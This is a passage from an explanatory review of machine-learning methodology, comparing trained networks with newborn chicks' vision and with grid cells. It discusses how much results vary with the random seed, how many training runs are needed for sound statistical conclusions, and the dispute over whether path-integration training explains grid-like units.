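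Nobody knows how to match the amount of experience either. Pandey and colleagues offer a rough calculation. If a visual system learns from one image every 100 milliseconds, an animal takes in 36,000 images per waking hour, and a newborn that sleeps half the time takes in about 430,000 on its first day and 3 million in its first week. The networks trained on 80,000 images, equivalent to a little over two waking hours. But they went through those images 100 times, which makes 8 million presentations, more than a chick takes in during its first week. Whether the networks had more or less experience than the chicks depends on whether repeated images count, and there is no agreed answer. The experimenters did match the range of things the chicks and networks could see.

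The pattern of errors is better evidence of a resemblance than the overall score, because it is harder to match by accident. Chicks tended to find the same viewpoints hard. When the researchers split the birds into two random halves, the halves' scores across the 12 viewpoints agreed with a reliability of 0.84. All the networks that learned from time, except the smallest transformer, matched the average chick's pattern as well as an individual chick did. But twelve viewpoints of two objects is a small sample, and some views may be hard for any system that starts from pixels.

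### Failing on the same things

If networks and chicks learn alike, networks should also fail to learn from the experiences that chicks fail to learn from. Chicks raised with an object that moves too fast or jumps about do not learn to recognise it properly. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, Wood and Wood (2024) found another such case. They raised some chicks with an ordinary virtual object and others with a line drawing of it, which showed its edges but no colour, texture or shading. All 11 chicks in the first group recognised their object from new viewpoints. Only 4 of the 12 in the second group beat chance, and they did much worse than the first group, despite more than 100 hours with the drawing.

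The chicks had imprinted less strongly on the drawings, which could explain the poor scores. The drawings also differed from the objects in colour and contrast. So Wood and Wood ran a version with flat red shapes, either filled in or in outline. Both groups imprinted equally strongly, and 8 of 12 chicks recognised the filled shapes while 1 of 10 recognised the outlines. But, as Wood and Wood say, a chick that shows no preference may still see the difference and not care about it. The chicks raised with drawings were also tested with drawings, so we can't tell from the results whether they failed to learn something in their first week or could not make out the test drawings in the second.

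Pandey, Wood and Wood (2024) made the same comparison with networks in *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains*. They report that transformers trained with the time-based objective learned to recognise ordinary objects but failed with line drawings, as the chicks did. Convolutional networks trained with the same objective learned from both.

This reverses the ranking from the earlier experiments. The convolutional networks scored higher on Wood's task, so judged by accuracy they were the better model of the chick. They now look like the worse one, because they can learn from something that chicks can't. Their built-in structure may let them extract shape from bare outlines, while a chick may first need to see real surfaces. But a shared failure is weaker evidence than a shared success, because learners can fail for many different reasons. The transformers' failure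 would count for more if they also had the chicks' trouble with fast and jumpy objects.

### Artificial chicks that have to act

These networks all learned from images that someone else had collected, whereas a chick decides where to go and what to look at. In a *newborn embodied Turing test*, researchers put a network in control of a virtual chick, raise it in the virtual chamber, and compare its behaviour with that of real chicks. The test needs no readout because researchers can measure the virtual chick's response as they do a real chick's, by where it spends its time.

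Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, raised 312 artificial chicks in copies of Wood's four conditions. The agents learned by reinforcement, which strengthens actions that lead to reward, and the only reward came from inside the agent, for seeing something new or hard to predict. The agents fell well short:

| | Real chicks | Artificial chicks |
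|---|---|---|
| Time near the imprinted object, with a blank screen opposite | 88% | 59% |
| Share that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Share that recognised the object from new views | 87% | 5% |

A further 21% of the agents reliably went to the wrong object, the one that looked most like the image they were raised with. The agents also differed widely from one another, even when they shared a recipe and a chamber, while the chicks were all much alike.

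The poor imprinting is not very surprising, because a reward for novelty gives an agent little reason to stay beside the one thing it already knows. In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024) therefore built in a motive to stay close by rewarding agents in proportion to how much of their view the object filled. Nearly all of the agents learned to seek it out.

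The task this time was to separate an object from its background. Each real chick had spent its first days with one object turning in front of one picture. In the tests, the chicks recognised the object in front of other pictures and from other angles. The artificial chicks failed to do this. When both objects appeared in front of the same background, whether old or new, the basic agents performed at chance. The background heavily influenced what they approached, much as it misleads the network that recognises ducks by the water around them.

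Garimella and colleagues then tried, in turn, larger visual networks, a memory for recent images, ten times as much training, and an artificial retina that passes on only what changes between one image and the next. None of these changes produced an agent that solved the task. Agents also failed when given visual networks already trained on huge collections of images. One of these networks was Segment Anything, which specialises in cutting objects out of pictures. Some units in these pretrained networks did separate the object from its background, so the researchers suspect that the agents had the information but did not learn which part of it to use.

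Real chicks may use motion to pick out the object, since the object turned and the background stood still. The artificial retina was meant to give the agents this clue, but it isolates the object only while the agent stands still. When the agent walks, everything in its view changes. A chick has to allow for its own movement, and it may bring to the task an ability to do this that the agents lack.

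These results limit what the readout studies can support. A network can hold the information that a chick uses without being able to act on it, and much of what impresses people about newborn chicks is that they act on it reliably within days. But the embodied agents had simple bodies and a single motive, and they represent only a small sample of possible recipes. Their failure is evidence against those recipes, not against general learners as a class.

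### Experience before hatching, and what is inborn

Animals start learning before they can see. Bursts of activity called *retinal waves* sweep across the developing retina without any light, and they help to shape the visual system. A network with random weights has had no such experience. In *Transformers Self-Organize Like Newborn Visual Systems When Trained in Prenatal Worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) used a simulator of retinal waves, with settings derived from chicks, to generate up to 160,000 images. They trained three sizes of transformer on these images with the time-based objective, using three seeds for each size.

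They then looked for three features of newborn visual systems: early layers that respond to edges, later layers that respond to shapes, and units in later layers that draw on larger parts of the image. The trained networks had all three features and the untrained ones had none. To test for shape, the team showed the networks 16 objects that combined four shapes with four colours. Untrained networks responded similarly to objects of the same colour, while trained networks responded similarly to objects of the same shape, even though they had seen no objects in training.

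The most convincing evidence comes from the control condition, in which networks trained on the same waves with the images in scrambled order developed none of the three features. The features therefore depended on the order of the images as well as their content. Similarly, rats that grow up watching films with scrambled frames develop fewer complex cells, a type of cell in the visual cortex.

Pandey and colleagues conclude that it is unnecessary to give genes a central role in organising the visual system, which goes further than their experiment supports. Their networks show that a general learner can reach this organisation from waves alone, but a real brain might reach it by another route, or by both together. The study also examines the networks' internals and not their behaviour, so it is unknown whether a transformer first trained on waves would do better on Wood's task. Retinal waves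 are also hard to separate from genetic influence, because the animal's own eye produces them. If a chick's genes build a retina that generates the right waves at the right time, the chick inherits its earliest visual experience.

Other work on chicks suggests that they inherit more specific tendencies. Wood and Wood acknowledge that studies have found predispositions that may shape early visual learning. Giorgio Vallortigara, Elisabetta Versace and others tested chicks that had hatched in darkness and seen nothing, so the chicks couldn't have learned any preferences by sight. The chicks more readily approached certain things, such as patterns arranged like a face and dots that move like a walking animal.

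This does not directly contradict the digital-twin results, because a preference for face-like things affects what a chick approaches, while Wood's task tests whether it recognizes an object from a new side. A chick could inherit the preference and still have to learn the recognition. The preference would even help it learn, since a bias towards things that look and move like a hen makes the chick more likely to spend its first days learning about its mother. But an inborn preference does count against the broader claim that a newborn starts with only a general learning system. The artificial chicks also imprinted reliably only after the researchers wrote attraction to the object into their reward, and in a real chick that attraction is inborn.

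Researchers could investigate this dispute further by training networks only on simulated retinal waves, then checking whether the networks respond differently to face-like patterns than to the same parts jumbled. If they do, even these preferences might come from general learning before hatching. If they don't, across many seeds and several kinds of wave, there would be a stronger case that chicks inherit something more specific.

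## How much do networks differ when only the random seed changes?

The artificial chicks that shared a recipe and a chamber still behaved quite differently. The recipe can't explain those differences, so they must come from chance. A researcher who changes a recipe needs to know how large these differences are, because the change only counts as a cause if it has a larger effect than a new seed would.

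### Where chance enters

The seed fixes a run's starting weights and the order of its training data. In language models, changing the order can also change the training examples themselves. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studies Pythia, a family of open language models. Pythia's training software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences of equal length, so each seed produces different sequences.

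Hardware adds a smaller source of chance. A graphics chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can vary with timing. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different total, and the gap can grow over thousands of training steps. Two runs with the same seed may therefore produce different networks unless researchers force the chips to add in a fixed order.

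As the duck example showed, if we train one network with each recipe, the two can differ by chance alone, even if changing the recipe had no effect. Giving both the same seed doesn't solve this, because changing the recipe also changes the course of training, and the same change might have had a different effect from another starting point.

Sellam and colleagues measured gender bias in their 25 BERT networks by using them in a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to. They scored bias as a correlation across 60 occupations, which is high if the system tends to link "she" to jobs that mostly women do and "he" to jobs that mostly men do. Continuing the training on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns lowered the average score from 0.42 to 0.26, a drop of 0.16. But two of the networks without this extra training, seeds 0 and 1, scored 0.37 and 0.57. A researcher who trained only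 one network per recipe could therefore have seen a change as large as the real effect, in either direction, from the seed alone.

Sellam and colleagues picked seed 1 for that comparison after noticing that it looked unusual, so 0.20 is not a typical gap. Still, the bias score varied widely across the 25 seeds, from about 0.1 to 0.7, while the system's accuracy stayed near 63%. Some of this spread was noise from the small classifier trained on top of each network, so they trained five classifiers per network and averaged their scores. These averages varied by 0.11, compared with the roughly 0.05 expected if the original seed had made no difference.

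### Alike on the standard test, far apart on another

Networks trained on a language task with different random seeds can behave almost identically on questions like those in the training set but differ on other kinds of questions. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had the same pre-trained weights and training examples, and differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the examples. On new questions of the same kind as the training set, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Any two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average, and every copy got the same 526 of the 9,815 questions wrong.

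McCoy and colleagues then tested whether the copies had learned the shortcut of predicting that one sentence implies another whenever it contains all of the other's words. For example, "the pilot called the chef" contains every word of "the chef called the pilot" but doesn't imply it. On swaps like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points, where random guessing would give 50%. The copies almost always failed on passive sentences, predicting for example that "the pilot was called by the chef" implies "the pilot called the chef", and the best copy scored 4%.

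So a researcher with a single copy might have reported that BERT handles word order moderately well, or that it can't handle it at all, and either report would have been correct for that copy. But all 100 copies had trouble with passives, so it is fair to attribute that trouble to the training recipe.

Later work also suggests that the copies fall into two groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that splitting the 100 copies by their scores on the word-overlap questions gives essentially the same groups as splitting them by the low-loss region where training ended. One group uses syntax and the other treats a sentence as a bag of words, and loss is higher between their regions. An average over seeds can hide such a split, so researchers should plot the individual runs before they report a mean.

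D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this phenomenon in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Similarly, a system with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions, so something other than the equations has to pick one. In training, the random seed often determines which network is returned.

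Underspecification differs from the case of the ducks in front of ponds. If water is a strong clue in the training photographs, any network that does well on them will probably use it, and retraining with new seeds will produce the same flaw. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. Under underspecification, a network could have scored just as well without the flaw, and some seeds avoid it. Training with several seeds is therefore an easy first diagnosis. A flaw in every run suggests a cause in the training recipe, while a flaw in only some runs suggests that the recipe doesn't determine whether it appears.

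D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 image networks that differed only in the random seed. They tested the networks on ordinary photographs, damaged versions of those photographs, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
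| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The networks' scores on ordinary photographs barely predicted their scores on the damaged ones, so choosing the seed with the best score on the usual test would not have produced the most robust network. The variation persisted in a larger network first trained on a huge photograph collection. After fine-tuning, it scored 86.2% on ordinary photographs, again with a standard deviation of 0.1, but the standard deviation on photographs with changed contrast was 1.9.

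The networks' scores in the ObjectNet row are almost the same, but any two networks disagreed on 51% of the pictures, compared with 16% for ordinary photographs. Part of this gap exists because ObjectNet is harder, and networks that make more mistakes have more chances to disagree. Still, networks with similar scores can behave quite differently on particular inputs.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar spreads in systems meant for hospitals. Ten networks that grade eye disease from photographs of the retina differed more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. The evidence on skin disease is weaker. Accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but small samples could explain the extra variation for most of the types they checked.

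They also pre-trained BERT Large, a bigger version of BERT, from five seeds and fine-tuned each network 20 times. On a task of rating how similar two sentences are, the networks scored between 0.87 and 0.90, but the correlation between their gender associations and real employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Networks with the same pre-training seed tended to have similar biases, so fine-tuning did not remove the differences caused by that seed. On StereoSet, a benchmark of social stereotypes, the five pre-trained networks differed by up to 3.35 points. That is more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard at the time, which differed in size, architecture and training data.

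### What recurs inside the network

Behaviour on the standard test varies little, but the same behaviour can come from different internals. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten copies of each of several image networks, changing only the starting weights. Unit 40 in one network need not correspond to unit 40 in another, so they did not compare networks unit by unit. Instead, they measured how differently each layer responded to every pair of 1,000 test pictures, which gives 499,500 distances per layer. They then computed the percentage of the variation in one network's distances that another network's distances account for. At 100%, the two layers arrange the pictures in the same way.

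The copies agreed almost perfectly in the first layer. Agreement fell with depth, to 44% in the last layer of one small architecture and 71% in another. The copies of the first architecture all had classification accuracies between 84.4% and 85.9%. In AlexNet, a larger network that neuroscientists have often compared with the brain, agreement fell to 62% in one late layer and rose to 84% in the next. Changing the starting weights reduced agreement about as much as training on entirely different pictures of the same categories.

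Most of the disagreement concerns pictures within a category. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the responses to all cats, all trucks and so on, and compared only the distances between these averages, agreement in the last layer rose from 44% to 88%. This makes sense because the objective rewards a network for separating cats from trucks, but not for placing one cat nearer to a second than to a third. Dropout, which silences random units during training, raised the 44% to about 65% at the best setting. Without averaging, agreement in the same layer was 74% when they used ordinary straight-line distance instead of correlation.

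These numbers matter for comparing networks with brains, because a good fit between one network and brain recordings doesn't show whether a network trained from another seed would fit as well.

Language models trained to predict the next word are similarly stable in some ways and vary with the seed in others. Van der Wal and colleagues added nine seeds to each of the five smaller Pythia models, which have between 14 million and 410 million weights, for a total of ten runs at each size. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent across seeds, and it began to climb at about step 1,000 of 143,000 at all sizes. Results from probes for seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and sentiment, also followed much the same course in every run.

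The individual answers were less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It settled at about 0.5. On four-option questions, where two random guessers would agree a quarter of the time, a kappa of 0.5 corresponds to two seeds giving the same answer on about five questions in eight.

Two of the 50 runs were outliers in accuracy, both at the largest size. Someone who trained a single model of that size, 410 million weights, would have had a one in five chance of getting an outlier. Both runs also had sudden spikes in the loss during training, which would have been a warning sign in the training log.

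Gender bias also varied a lot in these runs, but van der Wal and colleagues attributed this to small and unreliable benchmarks rather than real differences between models. Sellam and colleagues concluded that the differences in their own data were real. Their repeated classifiers do show that some networks reliably score higher than others, but always on the same 60 occupations, so the test might still be a poor measure of bias in general. A sensible new study would score every network on two separate sets of questions. If the seeds rank the same on both, the differences come from the networks rather than the questions.

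Whether particular mechanisms recur is harder to establish. Components with the same function might form at the same time in training, or they might sit in the same place in the network. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) treats these as separate questions in its plan to compare attention heads across nine seeds of the smallest Pythia model. The evidence on timing is fairly good. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that the climb at step 1,000 comes at the stage when other researchers saw several known circuits form in Pythia models of different sizes. These include the *induction head*, an attention head that helps a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

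*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four small language models trained from different seeds by mapping how strongly each attention head responds to different kinds of text. The four maps had very similar large-scale layouts, and each had a separate region for spaces and line breaks. The researchers could not explain the smaller differences because they had studied only one of the models closely.

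There is much less evidence for large models. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs of Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, but the checkpoints are not public. Much of the recent work on "feature stability" keeps the network under study the same and changes the seed of a *sparse autoencoder*. This is an extra network that researchers train to break a finished network's activity into many features, few of them active at once.

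Even so, the features often fail to recur. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) matched features between two autoencoder seeds and found partners for 91.8% of them in a dictionary of 512 features, but for only 54.5% in a dictionary of 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an average of 93.3% for a dictionary of 15 features, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large dictionaries. The instability may arise partly because two autoencoders can divide the same region of the network's activity differently. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), the features that seldom recurred under a new seed still lay in a region that did recur.

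If a researcher trains two networks, fits an autoencoder to each and finds different features, the difference may come from the autoencoders rather than the networks. The control is to fit two autoencoders to one network and measure how much their features differ.

### Why the run is the unit, and not the test item

Each question in a test set gives separate evidence about the network that answered it. But a new seed would change many of the answers together, so for a claim about the training recipe, 10,000 answers from one network amount to a single case. A drug trial has the same problem if it gives the drug to one patient and measures her blood pressure a thousand times.

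Suppose researchers train $R$ networks by one recipe and test them all on the same $N$ items. The uncertainty in their average score is roughly

$$\text{variance} \approx \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{N},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the spread between seeds and $\sigma_{\text{item}}$ is the spread in difficulty between items. More items shrink only the second term, which is why extra test images would not have helped in the two-run comparison that Knopov and Shvai re-examined.

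The standard deviation between seeds on the swapped sentences was 17 points. If two copies fine-tuned with the same recipe each answered 1,000 of these questions, a standard test that treats each question as a separate observation would count a gap of about 3.5 points as significant. Two seeds typically differ by far more than that, so the test would usually find a significant difference even though the recipe was the same.

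The random seed matters more for some networks than for others. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned BERT Base and BERT Large 1,000 times each on one task. The error rates had standard deviations of 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. The paper estimates that these would be 0.21 and 2.08 on an unlimited test set. Nearly all of the smaller model's spread therefore came from the limited number of test questions, while nearly all of the larger model's came from real differences between runs. For the smaller model, the top 15% of seeds on one set of questions beat the average by just 0.09 points on another, so their high scores on the first set were mostly luck.

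Sellam and colleagues handle both terms with a procedure called the Multi-Bootstrap. In each of 1,000 rounds, they draw 25 seeds at random from their 25, with repeats allowed, do the same with the 60 occupations, and recompute the difference between two recipes. They use the share of rounds in which the difference has the wrong sign as the p-value, the chance of seeing such a result if there were no real improvement. They tested whether training from scratch on the swapped pronouns beats adding them at the end. Resampling only the seeds gave p = 0.005, and resampling only the occupations gave 0.053. Resampling both gave 0.132, so the improvement that looked significant when only the seeds were resampled no longer did.

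What counts as an independent run depends on which stage of training the researcher changes. McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies are 100 independent cases for a claim about fine-tuning this particular BERT, but only one case for a claim about how Google pre-trained it. Likewise, D'Amour and colleagues had 100 fine-tuned networks but only five independent pre-trainings. Mehrer and colleagues recommend that neuroscientists treat networks like participants in an experiment and base their conclusions on groups of them.

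### How many runs are enough?

For a yes-or-no property, the arithmetic is short. Suppose that all $n$ networks under recipe A have the property and none of the $n$ under recipe B do. If the recipe made no difference, the $n$ successes could have fallen on any $n$ of the $2n$ networks with equal probability. Only two of these arrangements are as lopsided as the one observed, all on A or all on B. So the two-sided p-value, by what statisticians call Fisher's exact test, is

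$$p = \frac{2}{\binom{2n}{n}}.$$

| Runs per recipe | Best possible result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 1 against 0 of 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 of 2 against 0 of 2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 3 of 3 against 0 of 3 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 4 of 4 against 0 of 4 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 5 of 5 against 0 of 5 | 0.008 |

By this measure, a difference between one run of each recipe is no evidence of an effect. Even if all three runs of one recipe have the property and none of the three runs of the other do, the result misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Five runs per recipe is a reasonable minimum when researchers expect an all-or-nothing effect. Smaller effects need many more. If the true rates are 90% and 50%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 20 runs per recipe.

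If a property appears in none of three runs, its true rate could still be as high as 63%, since at that rate three runs would all lack it about one time in twenty. With five runs, the limit falls to 45%.

For a measured property, such as accuracy or a bias score, the useful quantity is $d$, the expected difference between recipes divided by the standard deviation between seeds. The difference between two averages of $n$ runs has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$ standard deviations. To detect $d$ with 80% probability at the 5% threshold, $d$ must be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

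$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

runs per recipe. An effect of one standard deviation takes 16 runs each, and half a standard deviation takes 64. For very large effects the formula is a little optimistic, and $d = 2$ needs five or six runs instead of four.

The number of runs needed to detect a change depends on the property being measured. D'Amour and colleagues' image networks varied by 0.1 points on ordinary photographs, so a handful of runs would be enough to detect a one-point improvement. On pixelated pictures they varied by 2.4 points, and detecting the same improvement would take about 92 runs per recipe. Detecting a ten-point change on McCoy and colleagues' swapped sentences would take about 46. Sellam and colleagues' reduction in gender bias was 0.16, with a spread between seeds of about 0.11, so detecting it would take around eight.

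Comparing each network with its own altered copy can reduce the number of networks needed. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of pairs needed is about $16(1-\rho)/d^2$. With $\rho = 0.75$, detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes 16 pairs instead of 64. Sellam and colleagues used this approach to compare networks after one million and two million training steps. Accuracy on the sentence task that McCoy and colleagues had used rose only from 83.7% to 84.4%, but five pairs were enough to detect the increase.

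To use any of these formulas, researchers first need an estimate of the spread, which they usually get from a few pilot runs of the unchanged recipe. The formulas also account only for random variation between runs, so a result that holds across fifty seeds can still disappear when a hyperparameter such as the learning rate changes.

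## Does learning to navigate explain grid cells in networks?

A setting that nobody meant to test, such as the learning rate or the format of a network's output, can produce a result on its own. Since 2022, neuroscientists have argued about whether this happened in a well-known series of navigation experiments.

*Grid cells* are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a brain region next to the hippocampus. As an animal moves around a room, each grid cell fires whenever the animal reaches one of many points that form a regular triangular lattice over the floor. Neuroscientists call the pattern hexagonal because each point has six nearest neighbours. Grid cells are grouped into modules, and the cells in a module share a spacing and orientation. The spacing grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next. The hippocampus contains *place cells*, which fire at one or several seemingly random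 spots.

*Path integration* means keeping track of your position from your own movement. For example, someone who walks ten steps north and ten steps east in the dark knows roughly how to get back. Many neuroscientists think the entorhinal cortex does this and that grid cells help it do so. Direct evidence is scarce because it is hard to disturb grid cells without disturbing the cells around them. An attractive test is therefore to train networks to path integrate and look for grid cells inside them.

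### The first networks with grid-like units

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained recurrent networks, which update an internal state at every step, to compute a simulated animal's position from its velocity. After training, some units fired in grid-like patterns, and others fired along borders or in bands. The grids were often square, while those in animals are hexagonal.

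Andrea Banino and colleagues reported in *Nature* the same year that grid-like units emerge "in a generic network trained to path integrate". Their network was more elaborate, and they trained one of its layers with 50% dropout.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues at Stanford then tried to explain why the two studies had found different patterns. They proposed a mathematical theory in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019) and developed it further in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023). They also found that Banino's most grid-like units were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. Smoothed noise is a useful control because it has bumps, and a few of its maps will look like lattices by chance.

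### What the network has to output

To train a network to report its position, researchers have to choose how its output represents that position. The simplest *target* is a pair of coordinates. Another is a large set of output units, each assigned to a spot in the arena and most active when the animal is there. Many researchers call these units place cells.

In the simplest version, each output unit's activity is a Gaussian, a smooth hill around its spot. Sorscher's team used a hill surrounded by a shallow dip, which they made by subtracting a wider hill from a narrow one:

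$$p_i(x) = \alpha_E\, e^{-d_i^2/2\sigma_E^2} - \alpha_I\, e^{-d_i^2/2\sigma_I^2},$$

where $d_i$ is the distance from position $x$ to the unit's spot, $\sigma_E$ and $\sigma_I$ are the widths of the two hills, and $\alpha_E$ and $\alpha_I$ are their heights. This is a *difference of Gaussians*.

The dip matters because the units inside the network have to combine into these outputs. Any pattern over the floor is a sum of waves, and the theory predicts that the inner units will adopt the waves that are strongest in the targets. In a large arena, the strength of a wave with spatial frequency $k$ is the square of

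$$\tilde p(k) \propto \alpha_E\sigma_E^2\, e^{-\sigma_E^2k^2/2} - \alpha_I\sigma_I^2\, e^{-\sigma_I^2k^2/2}.$$

For a plain hill the second term is zero, and the strongest component is $k = 0$, which is flat. If the dip is twice as wide as the hill and the hill is four times as high as the dip, the two terms cancel at $k = 0$, and the strongest waves are about $6.5\,\sigma_E$ long. For $\sigma_E = 12$ cm, that is about 78 cm. If the two heights are equal, the terms no longer cancel, and the flat component is the strongest again.

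Waves of the preferred length can run in any direction, and a further condition decides which ones combine. If the inner units' activity can't go below zero, as a neuron's firing rate can't, the theory favours three waves at 60 degrees to each other, which add up to a hexagonal lattice. Sorscher and colleagues tested these predictions on three kinds of network, including Banino's, and found the same results in each:

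| Shape of the target | Can inner units go negative? | Pattern inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| Wide hill without a dip | Yes | Square lattice |
| Hill with a dip | Yes | Irregular patches |
| Hill with a dip | No | Hexagonal lattice |

The squares appear because only a few long waves fit into a small square arena, and those waves run parallel to the walls. The theory therefore explains both earlier results.

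### Eleven thousand networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete asked how likely a network trained on path integration is to have grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks with different settings, a method called a *hyperparameter sweep*. They varied the architecture (four kinds of recurrent network), the function that turns a unit's input into its activity, the optimiser, the dropout, the starting weights, the random seed and the form of the target. For hill-shaped targets, they also varied the width, the depth of the dip and the number of spots per unit.

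The team counted a network as having learned the task if its estimate of position was off by less than 10 cm in an arena 2.2 m on each side. To look for grid cells, they used the *grid score*, which is high when a unit's firing map matches copies of itself rotated by 60 and 120 degrees better than copies rotated by 30, 90 and 150. They counted a network as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit scored above 0.8. This test is lenient, because a map with one triangular blob and no repeating pattern can pass it.

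Most networks learned to path integrate, but few had grid-like units. Networks trained on Cartesian or polar coordinates had none, and neither did networks trained on plain hills. Lattices appeared when the target was a *difference of softmaxes*, which has a dip as well as a hill. The softmax scales the hills so that the activity of all the output units adds up to one, which makes the hill and the dip cancel. The papers from Sorscher's team described a difference of Gaussians with equal heights, but the team's code used softmaxes. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the equal-height version, they found no lattices, as the wave calculation predicts.

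They then searched the range of heights in which the theory allows grids. Only one of 1,086 runs did better than the softmax version. In that run the hill was 3.57 times as high as the dip, close to the four-to-one ratio at which the two cancel. Two more runs with the same settings but different seeds gave poor grids.

Each network also developed only one module of grid cells, whereas real animals have several. The spacing of the lattice grew with the width of the target, which the experimenters had chosen. Schaeffer and colleagues then made the output units more like real place cells by giving each one several spots and using widths from 6 cm to 1 m. The networks still located the animal accurately, but the grid cells disappeared. The test made both changes at once, so it doesn't show which one mattered. According to the theory, a mixture of widths should be enough to remove the grids, because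 each width favours a different wavelength.

Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the experimenters had in effect built the lattice into the target. They doubted that anyone would have predicted grid cells from such networks without already knowing about grid cells.

### The reply

The Stanford team replied within months. In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) argued that hexagonal grid cells "robustly emerge precisely when prior theory predicts they should" and are absent when it predicts they should be. On this view, the theory in the 2019 paper already predicted the failures with coordinates and plain hills, so they are not evidence against it.

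They also disputed particular results, reporting that difference-of-Gaussians targets do produce hexagonal grids and attributing the contrary finding to a normalisation error. They said the grids also persisted when the width of the softmax target changed, and showed this for widths from 11 to 13 cm. They released new code in which plain hill-shaped targets gave square lattices, as the theory predicts.

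Sorscher and colleagues also answer the objection that real place cells have no dip. They treat the dip as a feature of the inputs to place cells, since other cells can inhibit a neuron even though it can't fire at a negative rate. The argument doesn't require place cells, either. Any set of stable spatial signals with the same pattern of similarities between positions would produce grids, because only those similarities enter the equations. Sorscher and colleagues present the target as a way to search for networks that path integrate, not as a model of how grid cells develop.

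Their theory does explain something, because it connects a measurable feature of the targets to the type of lattice, and it applies to three quite different architectures. Their networks also had properties that nobody had designed into them. The networks' stable states of activity lay on a surface shaped like a doughnut, as the activity of real grid cells does, and networks trained with mild penalties on large weights kept track of the animal beyond the walls of the training arena.

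Comparison with brain recordings does not settle the dispute. Sorscher and colleagues used their network to predict the firing maps of 778 neurons in rats, and it predicted them nearly as well as neurons from other rats did. But random maps with the same average and correlations as the recorded ones did about as well, as did Banino's network, which has no proper hexagonal cells.

### The second round

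Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) responded with more training runs in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. The original sweep had varied the target width from 8 to 20 cm, and the reply had covered only the middle of that range. The other known difference was that the original networks had 1,024 inner units and the reply's had 4,096. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues ran the wider sweep with 4,096 units and again found that the grids depended heavily on the target width, although every network still located the animal well.

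They also examined the new code that produced square lattices from plain hills. It used a more complex architecture with 50% dropout, like Banino's. Reducing the dropout or changing the optimiser removed the lattices without making the networks worse at path integration. Lowering the learning rate also removed the lattices.

The theory predicts that networks will favour hexagonal lattices over square ones if their activity can't go below zero. Schaeffer and colleagues' results directly contradict this, because the constraint raised both scores in their networks but raised square scores more, and hexagonal and square units appeared in the same network. They ruled out too little training as the cause because they had trained these networks 20 times as long as the Stanford team had.

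But their most important point is that path integration was neither sufficient nor necessary for the grids. The equations describe how inner units can best rebuild the targets, and velocity does not appear in them. One of the three architectures in the Stanford experiments received the position directly, so it never had to track movement, yet it developed hexagonal grids under the same conditions as the others. Sorscher and colleagues accept part of this in the 2023 paper, where they name that architecture as proof that grid cells don't imply path integration.

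The two teams also had trouble repeating each other's work. According to the notes to FieteLab's *Sorscher 2022 Reproduction*, the code that accompanies the 2023 response, Schaeffer's team had been unable to reproduce key findings of the 2019 paper. Sorscher's team released more code after the review of the 2022 paper, but it was written for an outdated version of its software library, so Fiete's group rewrote it.

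### "Can emerge" and "tends to emerge"

The two sides disagree less about their networks than about which claim the networks support. Let $s$ stand for one complete combination of settings, and $p(s)$ for the share of seeds that produce grid cells under it. The share of path-integrating networks that have grid cells is then an average,

$$P = \sum_s w(s)\, p(s),$$

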